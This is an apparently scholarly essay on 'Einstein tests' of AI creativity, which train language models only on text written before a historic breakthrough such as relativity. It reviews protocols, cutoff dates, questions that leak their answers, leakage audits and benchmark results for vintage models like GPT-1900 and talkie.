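Zahavy's wording suggests that models can't state new axioms, but much of his evidence concerns which theories they would prefer, since he argues that nothing would push a system away from Newton's theory. Wolf's complaint and Balani and Panda's also concern preference. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a little direct evidence. The models it tested did worse at abduction than at deduction, and in both they showed belief bias, the human tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. A useful test would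 give a model facts that fit the accepted theory awkwardly, without mentioning that anything is wrong, and record how often the model questions the theory. Running the test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training for results changes how often it does so, as Wolf hopes some incentive will.

A preference for departing from accepted theory is not useful on its own, because most departures are mistakes. The ability to judge which departures are right may matter most. Suppose one in a million proposals is a real advance, and a model accepts 90% of real advances and 1% of the rest. From a million proposals it will accept about 10,000 bad ones and probably the good one. Generating more proposals does not improve this ratio, because the bad ones increase in proportion. In mathematics a proof checker can reject nearly every error, which is one reason mathematics was the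 first field to see results like the proofs of 2026. But the checker only confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms, so it cannot be used to judge whether the axioms are worth having.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey by Moein Salimi and colleagues, separates generating hypotheses from selecting among them and concludes that abduction in language models is at an early stage. The studies it reviews used models with 3 to 72 billion weights, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current ones. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine newer models, including ones from the GPT and Claude families, on finding the law behind a system without being told the law's form. Of 321 submitted laws that ran but failed, 299 did worst either on conditions outside the data or on predictions far into the future. Some of those laws probably fit the data the models had.

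Historical cases could test a model's judgement more directly, if its training text ended before these cases were settled. Researchers could show the model Le Verrier's proposals of one unknown planet beyond Uranus and another near the Sun, along with what astronomers knew at the time, and ask how much to trust each. They could do the same with Einstein's light quanta and Bohr's 1924 proposal that energy is conserved only on average. Fair scoring would have to allow for the mistakes of experts at the time, such as Planck's misjudgement of light quanta.

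## What the Einstein test asks for and what it would show

An Einstein test gives an AI only what people knew before a historic breakthrough and checks whether it reaches that breakthrough. Limiting the AI to an earlier record in this way can test invention as well as judgement. Proposals for the test differ on what the AI may know, what the examiners may tell it and what counts as success.

### The protocol of January 2025

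Benrimoh and colleagues wrote the most complete version. They treat the great CDIs of the past as a labelled dataset, meaning a set of problems whose answers the examiners already know. A committee of subject experts, historians of science and AI researchers runs the test in six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and their training procedure, and the committee checks that nothing in it favours a particular answer.
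2. The committee reveals which breakthrough it has chosen. The system should work without any adjustment to suit that choice.
3. The committee supplies everything available before the breakthrough and nothing from after it. It may add real or simulated sensory data.
4. The developers train the system on this material, under the committee's eye. The system keeps access to the material and can retrain itself during the test.
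5. The committee poses questions that were open at the time. Historians help to word them so that they contain no hint, not even that an answer exists.
6. A separate team acts as the system's laboratory. If the system asks for an experiment that people of the period could have done, the team gives it the result. Otherwise the system has to invent the missing technique first. The team can refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did.

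The run ends when the system concludes that it has succeeded, persists with a wrong answer or gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues consider the option to give up essential, since the system might otherwise never stop. They also want limits on time, computing power and experiments, scaled to the breakthrough. To pass, the system must produce ideas that are formally equivalent to the historical ones or that encompass them.

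In May 2026 a shorter version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, with David Harel and Peter Stone as additional authors. The 2025 paper presents the test as a sign of coming superintelligence, whereas the new one uses it only to test whether AI can produce transformative science, and adds evolution to the examples. The laboratory also has more duties, since the experts must now make sure someone carries out the experiment if the system designs its own way around a missing technique. The new version drops an earlier discussion of why a failure might mean little.

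### Hassabis's version

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested something similar in a 2025 interview with *Time*. He proposed the best-known version in February 2026, which was to train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he made the proposal at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He also made it on 17 February at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The transcript of that talk, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), records him saying that current systems could not pass and that one that could was "still a few years away".

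Hassabis proposes this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. The test is an odd fit for that definition, because almost no human could pass it. His reasoning seems to be that a human brain once produced general relativity, so a system that can do everything the brain can should be able to do the same. On that reading, a machine that fails the test may still be as capable as an ordinary physicist. Passing also wouldn't show that the machine can plan or keep learning, two other abilities that Hassabis says current systems lack.

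He has not specified the questions, the number of attempts or the judges. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) interprets his proposal as requiring every step from observations to a system of laws, then predictions and a review of them. Under a looser reading, producing the right equations would be enough.

By July 2026 the test also had a variant for special relativity, with a cutoff of 1901. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes this variant and claims that no current AI could pass it, even with every physics text written before 1901.

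### Which cutoff is fair

A few years make a large difference to how much of the work remains.

| Text ends | Target | What the text already contains |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1901 | Special relativity | The ether experiments, Lorentz's contraction and local time, Poincaré on synchronising clocks |
| September 1905 | Special relativity | Also the exact Lorentz transformation and Poincaré's lecture on the principle of relativity |
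| End of 1906 | General relativity | Special relativity and Poincaré's sketch of gravity travelling at the speed of light |
| End of 1911 | General relativity | Also the equivalence principle and Einstein's first calculation of how the Sun bends starlight |

Benrimoh and colleagues suggest using everything available before the publication of special relativity, and Jeannot proposes a similar "scientific Turing test" with data up to 1905. But Poincaré published the exact equations in June 1905, before Einstein's paper came out in September, so a system could find them in its training text. The 1901 cutoff avoids this and is closer to what Einstein had read. He wrote in 1955 that he had known Lorentz's work of 1895 but not the later papers.

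The 1911 cutoff for general relativity seems generous because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by then. A system trained on text up to that date would only have to finish his project, though that took Einstein four more years. If Zahavy is right that the difficulty lies in forming the starting assumptions, a cutoff at the end of 1906 would be a much better test, because the system would have to notice for itself that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was significant.

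An earlier cutoff has a cost. Each year removed takes away text, and the years just before a breakthrough contain the most relevant physics.

### Questions that contain their answers

One of the sample questions that Benrimoh and colleagues suggest for special relativity breaks their own rule. In both versions, it asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein's theory was the first to predict time dilation clearly, and Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured it in 1938, so physicists before 1905 had no such effect to explain. A system asked to explain it would learn one of the theory's consequences from the question and could work backwards to the theory.

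It would need only a short argument. In the earlier example, a ship passes the Earth at 0.6*c*. Moving clocks run slow by a factor of 1.25 at that speed, and the principle of relativity, which was in print by 1904, implies that this holds for both sides. People on Earth then say that the ship's clock reads 4 seconds when the Earth's reads 5, while the ship's crew say that the Earth's clock reads 3.2 when their own reads 4. The Earth's clock can't show both 5 and 3.2 at the same moment. Both statements can be true only if the two sides disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, which is the idea Lorentz and Poincaré missed.

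A historically accurate question has the opposite problem, because a system could answer it sensibly and still fail the test. Physicists in 1900 wanted to know why no experiment detected the Earth's motion through the ether, and Lorentz's 1904 theory answers that well. Einstein's own question, about the magnet and the coil, leads more directly to relativity. But a large part of his achievement was picking that question out from everything else that seemed slightly odd in 1900, and a committee that asks it has already done that part for the machine.

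The experimental team's results could give away as much as the questions. Suppose a system with a 1911 cutoff follows Einstein's 1911 paper, calculates that the Sun bends a passing ray of starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, and asks for a measurement during a solar eclipse. Astronomers of the period could have made one. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to try in 1914, but the war stopped it. Under the rules, the team should report the true value, about 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein had no such measurement when he worked out the theory. It is also a strong hint, because the missing half of the bending comes from the curvature of space, the idea the 1911 paper lacks.

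Even a neutral question signals that the topic deserves attention. 虎嗅网 objects that the goal of current AI research always comes from outside, while Einstein's decisive step was to reject a premise of the question everyone else was asking. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary in China's *Science and Technology Daily* of Philip Ball's *Nature* feature on this year's attempts to build such models, concludes that AI is getting better at finding patterns but is still poor at judging which problems deserve stubborn effort. The committee could test this separately by giving the system only the old text, asking which accepted assumptions it would doubt first, and comparing its list with what physicists later gave up.

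### Deciding whether two theories are the same

Benrimoh and colleagues rely on experts to judge formal equivalence, which works well in some cases. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg wrote quantum mechanics using arrays of numbers, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger wrote it using waves. The two versions looked unrelated until Schrödinger and others showed within months that they give the same results. Checking a machine's theory for equivalence might require judges willing to do as much work.

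For relativity, however, judging a theory only by its formal content leads to mistakes in both directions. Lorentz's theory, as Poincaré completed it, would pass because it has the same equations as Einstein's special relativity, even though it keeps the ether. Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 theory already treated gravity as geometry, but it would fail because it had the wrong equations. If the aim is to detect a new concept, the 1913 theory deserves to pass more than Lorentz's does.

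The historical answer can also be a moving target. Two years after publishing the equations of general relativity, Einstein changed them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tells how he found in 1917 that they didn't allow a universe that stays the same size and added a term, the cosmological constant, to force one. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are receding, as the original equations had allowed. In modern notation the two versions are

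$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side the matter and energy in it. The version of 1917 becomes that of 1915 when Λ is zero, so the rule that an answer may encompass the original covers this case. Physicists now use the version with Λ, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

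A harder case is the theory of gravity that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1913. It was consistent, agreed with special relativity and was simpler than Einstein's. But it predicted that gravity doesn't bend light, which is false, and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction. A machine that proposed this theory from text ending in 1911 would fail the test despite having done first-rate physics.

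Judges also know what they are looking for. When a model trained on text from before 1900 wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses, as 张 reports, a modern reader thought of photons. One safeguard would be to rewrite the machine's proposals and those of real physicists of the period in the same style, mix them, and ask experts to rate them without knowing the source. Another would be to make the system calculate consequences of its theory, such as the orbit of Mercury, because it couldn't do this from a suggestive sentence alone.

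### How many passes are enough

According to Benrimoh and colleagues, reproducing even one CDI would be remarkable, and reproducing "say, 5 or 10" would be extraordinary. The May 2026 version does not specify a number.

The difference between one and five is larger than it sounds. Suppose a system has no real ability of this kind, but leaks, hints and lenient judges let it pass 5% of the time. Over ten different breakthroughs, it would get at least one pass with probability

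$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

and at least five with a probability of about one in 16,000. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if the same committee prepares all the texts. The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A developer who runs a model 10,000 times and publishes the best answer has done much of the selecting. The 2025 protocol limits this by letting the system itself decide when it has finished, but a fair test would also have to report every run.

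There may not be enough material for ten, because few breakthroughs have a clear date, a formal statement and a good written record of what came before. The best candidates mostly come from a few decades of physics, so developers can guess that relativity is likely to come up. They could then favour training methods that encourage doubts about absolute time without seeing the committee's choice.

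### What a failure would mean

The most serious objection to the test is that old text is too scarce to train a strong model. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* puts the training text of one pre-1900 model at roughly 22 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, nearly 700 times as many. Current models also owe much of their reasoning ability to further training on modern mathematics problems and computer code. Developers who leave this material out to avoid the risk of temporal leakage are testing a much weaker kind of system than the one people care about.

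A failed test is much weaker evidence against an AI design when the old text is poor. Suppose we think it equally likely that a design can or cannot produce disruptive insights. If a capable design would pass half the time and an incapable one never, a single failure lowers our estimate that the design is capable from 50% to 33%. But if the old text is so poor that even a capable design would pass only 1% of the time, a failure lowers that estimate only to 49.7%. A pass would also be hard to interpret, since a 1% chance of leakage would make an incapable design just as likely to pass.

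Benrimoh and colleagues concede that an AI could fail the test and still produce CDIs from today's much larger body of text. They reply that people become experts after reading far less than any language model does, so an AI with the right architecture should be able to produce CDIs from the old text too. This would be a good argument if the goal were to copy the efficiency of the human brain, but a machine that needs a thousand times more text than a physicist could still be very useful, because the text now exists.

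Examiners can check whether a failure is informative by giving the model ordinary problems from the same period, such as physics exam questions from 1900. If the model can't solve those, we can't infer anything about its creativity from its failure to discover relativity. If it solves them easily but never questions absolute time in many thousands of attempts, that would be real evidence for sceptics like Zahavy.

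A different remedy is to start with a strong modern model and remove the discovery from it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes deleting a result, along with everything that would let the model easily reconstruct it, and then asking the model to derive it again. The paper claims that success would imply the model had constructed the result, and failure that it had depended on stored fragments. But a model could succeed because traces of the result survived, or fail because the deletion damaged other abilities, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged for their experiment on algorithms. The method also suits a theorem or an algorithm better than relativity, which is part of modern accounts of particle physics, nuclear energy, astronomy and satellite navigation. A model without any relativity would have lost much of the physics that made it worth testing.

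### What a pass would mean

A clean pass with an early cutoff would refute the claim that language models are structurally unable to reach new axioms. It would be weaker evidence that they can make discoveries now, because people solved every problem in the test with ideas within reach at the time, and today's open problems may not be solvable that way. For example, nobody knows whether the theory that will reconcile relativity with quantum mechanics is simple enough to find or whether any feasible experiment could confirm it.

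*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that this uncertainty gives the test a use. If AI systems rediscover known theories, or find the laws of artificial worlds, but produce no comparable new theory of the real world, the obstacle may lie partly in physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to check. This is sensible, but the comparison would be convincing only if the same system attempted both tasks. A vintage model that passed would be a poor guide to what a modern model can do with modern physics, unless developers had built the two in the same way.

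### Asking for breakthroughs nobody has made

The prospective version avoids leakage by requiring answers that aren't in any text. In Benrimoh and colleagues' plan, the systems that reproduce historic CDIs go on to a second competition, where their developers train them on everything now available and the committee sets them unsolved problems. The committee starts with mathematics and physics, where people can verify an answer, and then tries fields such as medicine and politics, where several answers may be right. The 2026 version calls for new breakthroughs in a chosen area of research and warns that this would need much more time and money.

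The models no longer have to be trained only on old text, so the best available ones can take part. A failure is still hard to interpret, because perhaps nobody could have solved the problem in the time allowed. The committee could make a failure more informative by giving human researchers the same problems and a similar budget.

A middle option is to test a model on discoveries published after its cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with a pool of 30 papers, splitting them by whether they appeared before or after each model's cutoff. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers, which suggests that memory had raised scores on the earlier ones, although some of the cutoff dates are estimates. This method gives examiners an answer key and keeps the model at full strength. However, it can use only the last year or two of science, which may not contain a single CDI, and nobody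 can yet judge how important that work is.

The delay is the main weakness of any prospective test outside mathematics. Astronomers confirmed general relativity's prediction about starlight four years after Einstein finished the theory, and physicists first detected the gravitational waves it predicts in 2015, a century after he finished it. Scoring a new theory by its predictions also favours small corrections to the accepted one. Newton's theory with an adjustment for Mercury would have scored very well in 1910. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT whom 张 quotes, wants evaluators to consider a theory's simplicity and the range of things it explains as well as its accuracy. In 1915, general relativity would have done well on range but, in most physicists' eyes, badly on simplicity.

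## Experiments with models trained only on old text

Since late 2025, several small teams have trained vintage language models from scratch. Most of them wanted a tool for studying how people wrote and thought in the past. In his project Machina Mirabilis, released in April 2026, Michael Hla instead tested whether a model trained on no text from after 1900 could work out some of the ideas of modern physics.

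### Machina Mirabilis

Hla's base model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of English text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* cites the project as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, but the project's training text ends eleven years earlier than the test specifies, and its prompts describe the decisive experiments to the model.

After pre-training, Hla continued training on about 290 million tokens of physics texts, roughly 1.3% the size of the main collection. Text from before 1900 contains no examples written for instruction tuning, so Hla used a modern language model to produce them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, GPT-1900 wrote explanations for observations that the physics of 1900 cannot explain, and a modern model scored them.

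*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the public description of one version, gives the photoelectric effect, heat radiation and radioactive decay as examples. It reports a physics score of 0.58 without stating the scale, and names a later version, v11, as the best. The score comes from training step 385, where the model did best on the test, and choosing the step this way inflates the score. If 20 saved copies were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 0.1, the highest score would on average be about 0.19 too high.

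### A prompt that contains most of the discovery

In one of the test prompts, on the photoelectric effect, Hla lists seven observations and four assumptions of classical physics, then asks which assumption is false.

The evidence against the wave theory of light includes Lenard's finding that brighter light does not make the electrons it ejects from a metal faster, and Millikan's measurements of how those electrons' energy depends on the light's frequency. Both came after 1900, so a list of evidence that makes the wave theory look false has to include results that the model could not have read about. Supplying experimental results in an Einstein test is reasonable, but Benrimoh and colleagues' protocol requires the system to ask for them.

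The list of assumptions gives away even more. In the history of relativity and quantum theory, the assumption that physicists had to give up was usually one that they had never stated. Here the prompt states it, puts it next to three others and says that one of the four is wrong. A model that picks at random will be right 25% of the time. If someone runs the prompt ten times and looks for a good answer, random picking will find the false assumption at least once with probability

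$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$$

A judge that also reads the explanation can give a lower score to a lucky pick, but the explanation is easy once the model has made the right pick. If it is false that light delivers its energy continuously, then light delivers it in separate portions, and that part of Einstein's idea fits into one sentence. The model still has to find that the energy of each portion is proportional to the light's frequency, and the equation that follows from this, because the prompt gives neither.

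In answers to such prompts that Hla singled out, GPT-1900 stated that light is made up of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. The first statement is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal, but old books contain much of the thinking behind it. Newton described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century books on optics explain why physicists later rejected that view. In 1881 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that electricity comes in definite portions. A model that applies that description to light is making a good combination in Boden's sense, and it may also be falling back on an older theory.

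Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason in any meaningful way, though it showed glimpses of intuition. Outside tests support the conclusion about reasoning. *A Language Model from 1913* tested several vintage models on school science questions, most with four possible answers. On the harder half of the questions, the GPT-1900 base model got 23.9% right, about what guessing would achieve. The later physics training may have helped with physics questions, but it is unlikely to have taught the model general reasoning.

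A model trained only on old text can describe a new phenomenon in old terms without understanding it, and its fluent prose makes this easy to miss. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the Zhou dynasty's rules for ritual jade. Both answers were grammatically flawless but wrong.

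Removing the list of assumptions from Hla's prompt would help separate insight from guessing. So would adding a matched prompt whose observations contradict a different assumption on the list. A model that had only learned during reinforcement learning that the judge rewards doubts about continuous energy would give the same answer to both prompts.

Hla also trained a sister model on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to the model's description, titled *GPT-1905*, its knowledge includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. The cutoff suits a test on relativity because it comes before Poincaré's exact equations, but the description reports no such test.

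### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a much larger model, with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, and chose that date because American copyright on such works has expired.

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation but trained on recent web pages, so any difference between the two must come mainly from the text. The twin did better on standard tests, especially on knowledge. When they removed the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

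Part of the remaining gap comes from poor scanning. Text from 1930 was originally on paper, and the software that turns page images into text makes many mistakes. A sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is full of stray symbols and broken words. In controlled experiments, models trained on such raw text reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on the same works typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If we count the cleaned text at 70% of its length, talkie's 260 billion tokens are equivalent to about 180 billion tokens of human-transcribed text.

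The test most relevant to new concepts used computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed the models a few short Python functions and asked them to write others. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. Vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single line or a small change to an example.

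In talkie's best result, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "hfy". talkie had to write the function that undoes this. It copied the line and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions. That may be right, but in 100 attempts a near copy with a lucky change could also succeed. The result shows that a model can use a notation absent from its training text when the prompt supplies examples, but Einstein had no such examples when he developed relativity.

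Levine and colleagues also proposed testing whether vintage models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff. Their examples were Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. They reported no results. Turing's paper would be a hard target for talkie, whose training text is mostly English, because the problem Turing solved came from a 1928 German textbook. English-only models face the same difficulty with relativity and quantum theory, since much of the relevant physics appeared in German and French.

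They hoped to release a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. There is no sign that they did. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-weight version as one of the largest models of its kind.

### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which appeared in June 2026. The model has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. Only 0.13% comes from papers of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, so the training data contains little of the specialist literature a physicist would know.

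TypewriterLM's main novelty is how its developers tuned it to follow instructions without teaching it modern language. They built each answer from a passage published before 1914. A program discarded any answer containing a word that was not in the passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Numbers had to be in the passage too. This produced 1,000 examples. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote matching questions for them, and people checked the questions. In a second version, TypewriterLM itself learned to write questions for given answers, which yielded 287,860 question-answer pairs.

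The ban lowered the quality of the answers surprisingly little. On 376 requests that a person of the period could have answered, a modern judge preferred the better version of TypewriterLM to GPT-1900 in 46.5% of comparisons, even though Hla had tuned GPT-1900 on text that a modern model wrote freely. The method has a different drawback for a discovery test, because a model tuned to answer as old books do gets little practice in contradicting them.

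Ranke-4B, from economic historians at Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with 4 billion weights each, trained on 80 billion tokens. According to daily.dev, the versions have training data ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The team built them for research in the humanities and social sciences, but researchers could also use such a series to test whether a model comes closer to an idea as its cutoff approaches the date of the discovery.

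### How strong these models are

*A Language Model from 1913* compares the base versions on three tests. The first two are the easier and harder parts of the school science questions. In the third, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday situation. Guessing scores about 25% on each.

| Model | Text ends | Weights (billions) | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
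|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The best vintage model thus performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with an eighth as many weights. Qwen3-4B performs far better than all of them, though it is a small model by current standards.

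Some of the gap comes from the style of the questions. When the TypewriterLM team rewrote a set of everyday situations in 1800s prose, its model's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The modern model still scored 14 points higher.

A comparison between models of similar size supports the same conclusion. GPT-1900 scores about 0.14 on CORE, an average over many tests on which guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) reached 0.384 with a model of 3.8 billion weights trained on 65 billion tokens of modern text. He used about three times as much text as Hla used for GPT-1900, so the age of the text doesn't explain the whole difference.

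Vintage models predict their own period's language well. *Chronologic*, a benchmark built from historical books, measured the probability each model assigned to the right words for gaps in old texts. talkie's base version chose correctly 39.5% of the time, its modern twin 18.2%, and a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen only 10.8%. When the models had to write their own answers to knowledge questions, talkie got 20 to 23% right and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98%. Recognising a period's sentences is evidently much easier than producing correct ones, which a discovery requires.

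These models fail at school science, so their failure to find relativity is almost no evidence about language models in general. A larger model could provide better evidence, but only if there is enough old text to train it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which should support a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A trillion tokens is a fifteenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

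### How later knowledge gets in

Temporal leakage most often comes from wrong dates. The TypewriterLM team found that their model reproduced the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. The probable source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library catalogue gave the starting date of the series, so the filter let through every later volume. For the same reason, an earlier version of the model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

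Daniel Göttlich of the Ranke-4B team wrote on Hacker News (2025), an online forum, that as a precaution they drop documents whose date is doubtful and use the latest date when a document has several possible ones.

A correctly dated book can still contain text added later. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Levine and colleagues found that newer scanning software, which uses language models to read difficult pages, can also insert made-up modern details, so they used older software and accepted more spelling errors.

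Tuning can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then on the judgements of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's average rating of its answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

A judge that scores answers during reinforcement learning can teach the model physics as well as style. If the judge gives higher scores to answers suggesting that light comes in quanta, the model will eventually favor that idea too, even if its training text contained nothing modern. This is a serious worry for Machina Mirabilis, because its judge scored explanations of the same effects on which Hla then tested the model. A safer design would reward only clear writing and correct arithmetic, and would keep the physics of the test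 out of the reinforcement learning.

### Measuring a leak

Researchers look for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. They add up the training penalty over all the tokens of a description, convert it into bits and divide by the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

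A byte is roughly one letter. If a description is 80 bytes long and the penalties add up to 66.5, the surprise is 66.5/0.693 = 96 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by the number of bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise rose for events after 1930, climbed most for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The TypewriterLM team did the same with their own 2,344 events. They also asked the tuned models to explain and date the 1,744 of these events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly. Under the looser of their two standards, an answer counts if it adds something true that was not in the question.

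| Model | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1.24 | 1.60 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1.14 | 1.61 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TypewriterLM's rise of 0.37 bits per byte adds up to 37 bits over a 100-byte description. The model therefore assigns such a description a probability about a hundred billion times lower than it assigns to one of the same length about an earlier event.

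A rise of this kind is consistent with a model that has seen no later text, but it doesn't prove that. Descriptions of later events contain unfamiliar names and words, which raise the surprise even if the model has seen other text from that period, and a handful of leaked documents would hardly change the average for a whole decade. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found a related problem in models that forecast current events. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions, because a model's knowledge is more relevant to the months just after its cutoff. Auditors usually read this pattern as leakage.

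The figures for later events also need correcting because a model recalls only some of the events in its training text. Under the stricter standard, which also requires the right year, TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the earlier events, or about one in sixteen, and one of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalls later events in its text at the same rate, one success suggests that the text contains around 16 of them. The looser standard suggests about 35. These are rough estimates and probably too low, because the text probably covers later events less thoroughly than earlier ones.

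Later text can leak into the training data without showing up in conversation. Levine and colleagues say that talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. But when The Decoder reported on the model, talkie was predicting that no second world war would come, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away."

Even a partial leak can distort a result. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If it closes a fraction *w* of the distance, the squared error shrinks to $(1-w)^2$ of its former size, so the saving is

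$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the true outcome removes 75% of its squared error, and one that moves it 30% of the way removes 51%. The formula applies to forecasts, not theories, but a few sentences about relativity in a mislabelled journal could similarly give a model much of what it would otherwise have to discover.

Ideas are also harder to audit than events, even with better filters, because a model might derive an idea that was not in its training text. The year Czechoslovakia became a republic can't be deduced, so a model that reliably gives it must have been trained on text containing it. If a model's output includes the claim that moving clocks run slow, the claim could come from the training text or from the model's own reasoning, and the experiment is meant to determine which.

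Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by planting known leaks in one of two otherwise identical models. Researchers could similarly train several copies of a small model on the same old text, add ten modern pages about relativity to one copy's training data, a thousand to another's and none to a third's, and give them all the same prompts. If ten pages were enough to produce the "discovery", nobody could trust a similar result from a collection with a leak of that size. Vergnes's model cost $998 to train, so a small team could afford an experiment with a few copies.

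## Tests with disguised discoveries and invented worlds

Vintage language models are too weak for their failures to be informative, so other researchers test strong modern models and try to stop them from repeating their training data. Some disguise a known discovery, and others simulate a world with invented laws.

### Disguising known solutions

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can solve research problems without seeing the answer. In an early abstract, Mishra and colleagues said they would rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their fields' vocabulary. The full study uses more ordinary research, drawn from 1,214 papers accepted for 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

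For each paper, one language model read the abstract and described the problem without the solution. Another model, the solver, was given only that description and proposed a method without searching the web. A critic running on the same model as the solver sent weak drafts back for revision, and an outside model then accepted or rejected the result. A judge model then scored each proposal. A proposal succeeded if it scored at least 4 out of 5 both for feasibility and for solving the problem, and it counted as a rediscovery if it also matched the published method.

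The best solver, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 79% of the problems but rediscovered the published method on only 14 to 19%. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as evidence of real problem-solving, since a model that reproduced the paper from memory would have matched its method. But a model can also arrive at a different method by reproducing other papers. For one problem, the published method came from research on spiking neural networks, which imitate the brain's electrical pulses, while GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller model, Mistral-24B, both proposed well-known probabilistic methods. Nobody implemented any of the proposals, and the success rate depends heavily on which model judges them. The Chinese model Qwen-235B succeeded 44% of the time when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge and 67% when a Qwen model was.

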